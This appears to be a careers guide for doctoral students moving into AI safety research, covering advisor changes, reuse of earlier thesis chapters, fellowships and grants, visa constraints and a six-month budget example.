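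Transferring to another university is usually the slowest route. It means a new application, often with a reference from the advisor the student wants to leave, and the new department may require its own courses and exams. In *I switched to the wrong PhD program. What do I do now?* (2021), an anonymous computer science student describes leaving a university in the American Midwest to live with a fiancée and to branch out. After more than a year trying to work with the new advisor, the student thought the move had been a big mistake. One post can't show how often transfers go wrong, but a student who regrets one has already left the first advisor and may have few papers with the second.

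Two members of the AI Safety Support panel ran into problems at their universities that a transferring student could easily miss. Rachel Freedman had not expected Berkeley's finances to affect her, but for a while there weren't enough desks, and for most of one semester there was no usable Wi-Fi. Lewis Hammond had liked the idea of a short British PhD, but halfway through he found it "way too short" and very hard to extend.

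### Using the old work

A doctoral thesis often consists of two or three pieces of research, each roughly the size of a published paper. These don't always have to be closely connected, especially at universities that accept a set of papers with an introduction and a conclusion. A student with one or two finished papers on the old topic may therefore be able to keep them as chapters and write only the rest on AI safety. The committee decides whether the combination is acceptable, so the student should ask its members before starting the new work. A shared method can help connect the parts. For example, two papers on detecting unusual medical scans and one on detecting unusual behaviour in a language model could make a reasonable thesis on anomaly detection.

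This can change the result of the earlier worked comparison, where switching beat finishing over five years only if *s*, the value of a student's year of safety research, was above 0.6. If the old chapters save a year, the student does 1.5 years of safety research before graduating and three years of full-time work afterwards, for a total of 1.5*s* + 3. Finishing first gives 3.5, so the threshold falls to 0.33. If revising the old chapters takes three months out of the research time, the threshold is 0.4 instead.

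With a cut-off after two years, the student spends 1.5 years on safety research whether or not they keep the old chapters. Someone who expects to have very little time therefore has more reason to focus on starting than on saving chapters.

### How much the advisor's own field matters

The four students on the 2021 panel mostly advised choosing a good advisor over one who works on safety. Pablo Moreno, whose university had almost nobody who knew about AI safety, said a good supervisor could make a huge difference in avoiding burnout. Casper thought people gave too much weight to finding an advisor who explicitly works on safety and too little to the other students in the lab. If forced to choose, he would lean towards the good advisor and do safety work on the side, for instance by writing a survey paper. Hammond gave this advice most strongly, but his example was undergraduate research,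 where the aim is to get into a competitive master's or PhD. A student halfway through a doctorate has already been admitted and has less time left to use general training.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that a student probably won't pursue an idea their supervisor hates, even if it is good. It also warns against posts tied to a single grant, because they remove the freedom it describes as the best thing about a PhD. It suggests asking beforehand whether the supervisor would reject most of a student's ideas. A student who is already enrolled can answer that from experience. If the advisor has turned down three reasonable safety proposals, a fourth is unlikely to be accepted, however good the advisor is at other things.

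The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Moreno wanted a supervisor who was open to new topics and would let students go to AI safety camps and conferences, so his idea of a good advisor included freedom. Gleave suggests judging advisors on their research, mentoring and interest in safety, and on how much choice they give students over projects. For someone who wants to switch, that choice matters more than the advisor's interest in safety, because an outside collaborator can supply knowledge of the field but can't overrule an advisor who rejects the topic.

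A commenter on Gleave's post objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and unclear writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than working under an advisor who does not do clear, honest research. Gleave agreed that students should look for such an advisor and ask the lab's current members hard questions. But he had seen plenty of people become fine researchers under weaker advisors, because they also learned from classes, labmates and peer review. He added that a PhD instills habits often missing from AI safety research, such as comparing a method against a baseline and running an experiment several times.

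Advisors willing to supervise safety research are easier to find than they were in 2018. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". In 2024, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that student demand for advisors had pushed some academics who study language into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. A professor with no record in safety may therefore be open to supervising a safety project, although well-known safety groups probably have more applicants than places.

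80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is a starting point for finding a new advisor or co-advisor. It lists 58 people, including 11 under interpretability and 13 under truthful and honest AI. The entries need checking, since Krueger is still listed at Cambridge. The list also includes nobody from Oregon State, where Turner found an advisor for his alignment thesis.

### Talking to the advisor

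The student should get confidential advice before raising the matter, as Turner did. A university ombuds office or student advice service is usually safer to approach first than a professor in the same department, but the student should ask what it keeps private. A student on a research assistantship also needs to know what the grant requires and when its funding ends.

The next step is to write a proposal of about a page. Gleave recommends writing up the best ideas in one or two pages and showing them to safety researchers, who can say whether the work would help, and to other AI researchers, who can say whether it is feasible and technically interesting. Freedman advised presenting one's interests to any supervisor as an extension of the supervisor's recent work. Moreno suggested reading the supervisor's papers and asking why each one matters. George Heilmeier, a former director of the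 American defence research agency DARPA, left a list of questions that suits such a proposal well: what the project is trying to do, in plain words; how people do it now; what is new; who would care; what could go wrong; how long it will take; and how to check progress halfway.

Casper recommended being as ready to talk about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. This is sensible with a sceptical advisor, as long as the student intends to work on the near-term problem. An advisor who agrees to a thesis on debugging biased models may object if the topic becomes AI takeover a year later. It is also better to show such an advisor conference papers than forum posts. Casper said in 2021 that a good blog post could be worth putting on a CV in AI safety, but according to Transformer, some established academics still distrust LessWrong.

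The student should bring a plan for the unfinished work to the same meeting. It should list what the student has promised under the grant and to co-authors, what the student will finish and by when, and who will take over the code and data. This gives the advisor a practical reason to cooperate. The student can also ask for a three-month trial with a review date, which is easier to accept than a permanent change.

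Advice differs on when to approach other professors. Legunsen told Wu to keep the current advisor informed and to be able to say honestly that Wu had done everything possible before giving up. He still named several professors to contact in the meantime, and told Wu to send reminders and not take slow replies personally. An advisor who hears about the search from a colleague may feel deceived, so a student whose advisor is likely to be reasonable has good reason to tell them first. If the advisor controls the student's pay and has already dismissed AI safety, it is safer to sound out one or two professors discreetly before telling the advisor.

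A student who is changing advisors should not resign until the new advisor has agreed in writing to take them on and said where the money will come from. They should also talk to the new group's students and postdocs. Hammond wished he had done this before starting his own PhD, because when a professor is very busy, the senior members of the lab may do most of the supervising.

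## Paying for the change

A professor who takes on a switching student also has to fund that student, unless the student brings their own funding. How much of their current funding students can keep depends on where it comes from.

A research assistantship usually ends when the student stops working on the grant that funds it, but some advisors, if asked, will keep paying until the end of a semester in return for finished work. A student can normally keep a teaching post after changing topic or advisor within the department, but departments often fill these posts one semester at a time. A university fellowship normally continues if the student changes advisor and ends if they transfer to another university. In the project-funded posts common in Europe, the student is often an employee, so leaving the project means resigning.

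### American fellowships and British studentships

The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship pays the student $37,000 a year and gives the university $16,000 in place of tuition. It lasts three years, which the student can spread over five. After the first year, the student can take it to another university. According to Georgia Tech's *NSF GRFP FAQ 2026*, they can also change their main field of study then, provided the new programme is eligible.

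The two spare years can help with a switch. Georgia Tech's *Important Information for All NSF GRFP Fellows New and Current* describes a "reserve" year, in which a fellow gets no money from the NSF but can take a research or teaching post. A fellow whose old lab is still paying could put the fellowship on reserve, finish the promised work and start drawing the stipend again under a new advisor. Fellows can only reserve whole years, so this needs planning. In a paid year, a fellow can add a stipend from a private funder with the university's approval, but has to give up the NSF stipend to accept a federal one, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Taking a semester off for a safety programme is harder, because the NSF requires full-time enrolment except during medical or military leave.

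Most students who want to switch are too late to apply for the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, because doctoral students have to apply in the first year of their first graduate degree. The fellowship is also limited to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. The NSF excluded second-year students in 2025. Some faculty members petitioned against the change (FABBS, *NSF Makes Late Changes to GRFP Solicitation*, 2025), but the NSF kept the exclusion for the next round, which had a computer science deadline of 20 October 2026. Turner decided to switch in his second year, so he could not have applied under these rules.

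British studentships allow less freedom to change topic. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, pays universities, which pay the students. UKRI tells universities to approve a major change of topic only in exceptional circumstances. The research must also stay mostly within the area UKRI offered the money for. A student with money for machine learning could reasonably argue that detecting deception in language models falls within that area, but a student with money for battery chemistry could not. The university decides, and UKRI does not take enquiries from students about the decision.

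A student can transfer a studentship to another university, but the new university has to accept the original start date, length and submission date, so the time spent on the old topic still counts. If the grant supports several students, it stays with the first university, and the two universities have to arrange the money between themselves.

UKRI has looser rules on outside income. A student can keep the studentship while receiving other money, but the university suspends it for any period in which other awards cover its full cost. The university should also suspend it during a paid placement. Suspensions make the end date later and can normally total up to 12 months, so a ten-week safety programme would pause the studentship without ending it. A student who decides to leave with a master's degree may be able to keep the stipend until they submit their master's dissertation.

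### Visas

For an international student, interrupting enrolment can be more serious than losing income. Students on the F-1, the usual American student visa, generally have to stay enrolled full-time, and they can lose the right to stay in the country if they take leave without the international office's approval. Outside research or a summer programme that comes with a stipend may count as work and need permission.

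In Britain, the university sponsors an international student's visa. It has to report a suspension of studies to the government and may have to end its sponsorship. Visa restrictions apply even to the 12 months of family or medical leave that universities must allow UKRI students. Some international students also need a security clearance called ATAS for sensitive technical subjects, and changing topic can require a new one even without a break in studies. Students should show the international office their plan before resigning from anything.

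### How Marius Hobbhahn paid for safety research

Hobbhahn, who had come to doubt that his Bayesian research would help with AI safety, found outside money for safety work without leaving his PhD in Tübingen. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. That is about $3,300 a month. The same team ran both funds.

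He had already tested his interest at the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme. He writes on his EA Forum profile, mariushobbhahn, that it influenced his decision to go deeper into the field. When he got the grant, he had a good record of publishing safety research on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. A student without that record would have had a weaker application.

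Hobbhahn published several papers with established researchers and then founded Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems will pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate (scheming). He may not have finished his PhD. Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* dates it to 2020–2023, and he wrote on the EA Forum that he was "previously doing a Ph.D.", but neither source mentions that he received the degree.

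The fund had good reason to publicise this grant, which was one of many. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and an acceptance rate of 37.4%. Smaller sums also went to people who needed less than Hobbhahn. For example, Alan Chan, at Mila, got $12,321 for a four-month research visit to Cambridge, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

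### Why outside money helps, and what it leaves out

A student with a full fellowship needs a new advisor's time but not their funding. An NSF fellow saves the university or the advisor up to $53,000 a year, so a professor who is curious about AI safety but has no grant for it can still take the student on. Funding would not have helped Wu at Cornell, because Legunsen already had more students than he could supervise.

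A willing professor with no money can also apply to a funder. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a grant of up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at David Krueger's new safety lab.

A short grant is less persuasive. If it lasts nine months and the thesis will take three years, the professor will want to know who will pay after the grant ends. A grant for living costs may also leave out tuition, health insurance and computing. The University of Oregon's *National Science Foundation* page lists health insurance and $1,000 a year for research among the benefits for NSF fellows, but a student with a private grant has to ask whether the university will offer the same. Computing costs vary widely. The Long-Term Future Fund once gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for one paper, while MATS gives each participant a computing budget of $8,000 a month.

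Recent swings in American research funding have made a student's own funding more valuable. The number of NSF fellowships fell sharply in 2025 and rose to a record in 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. For 2026–27, the NSF offered fellowships to about 18% of applicants (2,500 of nearly 14,000). It expects to award 1,500 in the next round, which would be about 11% if as many people apply.

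The White House asked for deep cuts to the programme for both 2026 and 2027, then proposed in July 2026 to expand it. Few switching students can apply, so these changes mostly affect them indirectly. When fewer students bring their own funding, more of them compete for positions paid from professors' grants. Professors who can't predict next year's federal funding will also hesitate to promise a newcomer three years of support.

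### What is open in December 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is probably the best match for a student already enrolled in a PhD. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large grantmaker, and this programme covers graduate study in any country. It prefers applicants who can't get enough money elsewhere, but it also considers whether their existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. A student whose research assistantship ties them to their old topic therefore has a case for funding despite already having a salary.

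Applicants must submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and transcripts. Recipients must report other income and changes in enrolment, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant. Cecil Abungu, a past recipient, used a grant to support his PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. He said that without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree.

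Older advice often recommends the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. Its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that most of the remaining money would go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider the same applications. The platform was expected to give out $15–25 million in its first round.

In August 2026, EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It accepts individuals but is mainly looking for people starting new projects. Its launch announcement lists a PhD among the safer options applicants may have to choose if money doesn't come in time. A student will probably do better proposing research with a clear result than asking for help with a degree.

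| Source | What it offers | How to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No fixed amount; covers graduate study and independent study | Any time; aims to review within six weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000, for individuals or organisations | Any time; slower replies in the first months |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed amount, for individuals or organisations | Any time; rounds about every three months |
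| MATS | Ten weeks at $5,000 a month, with housing, meals, travel and computing | Three programmes a year, each with its own deadline |

The table does not include the most obvious source of funding for a switching student, the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. These were open to existing doctoral students who had no other funding for research on existential risks from AI. They paid tuition for five years, plus $40,000 a year in the US, Britain and Canada and $10,000 for research costs. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and it has given no date for reopening it.

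The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports current doctoral students if they work on how AI systems cooperate with each other or with people. Its 2026 round closed on 16 November 2025, according to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, so a student who missed this autumn's dates can prepare for next autumn. Some technology companies also offer PhD fellowships, but several accept only students nominated by their university, so a student can start by asking the department's graduate office.

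### A budget for six months without pay

Suppose a student at the University of Glasgow loses their pay in January and the new advisor can't start paying until July. The university's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels* lists a stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for British students in 2026–27. For half a year, the student would need £10,903 for living costs and £2,619 for the fee, or £13,522 in total. This budget leaves out health insurance because a British student can use the National Health Service. An international student would usually owe a much higher fee.

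The table compares four ways to cover the gap. Its figures are based on assumed teaching pay of £20 an hour and no university fee during a leave of absence. The paid programme is Pivotal Research's nine-week London fellowship in summer 2026, which paid a basic stipend of £6,000.

| Option | Money coming in | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| A grant for the full cost | £13,522 | Nothing |
| Six hours of teaching a week | £3,120 | £10,402 |
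| Leave, with a nine-week paid programme | £6,000 | £4,903 |
| Unpaid leave | Nothing | £10,903 |

The University of Sheffield's *Information for UKRI scholarship holders* recommends teaching at most six hours a week, including preparation and marking. To cover the whole gap, the student would have to teach 26 hours a week, which would leave little time to learn a new field. Teaching is a much better option in the US, where a standard post of about 20 hours a week often covers both the stipend and tuition.

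The paid programme leaves a smaller funding gap than teaching and comes with a mentor. Pivotal also offered up to six months of further funding for strong projects, which could close the gap, but a student can't count on it. While on leave, the student may lose their desk and meetings with the advisor. The grant is the only option in the table that pays for six full months of research under the new advisor.

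An American semester costs more. Half of a year's NSF fellowship award is $26,500, and health insurance may be extra. The university has to cover any tuition above the NSF's allowance for NSF fellows, but it doesn't have to do this for a student with a private grant. Before applying, the student should get the actual bill and ask whether the department will waive any of it.

Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks but doesn't guarantee it, and a rejected applicant needs time to try elsewhere. A student whose pay stops in June should apply by February and ask the department about autumn teaching posts at the same time.
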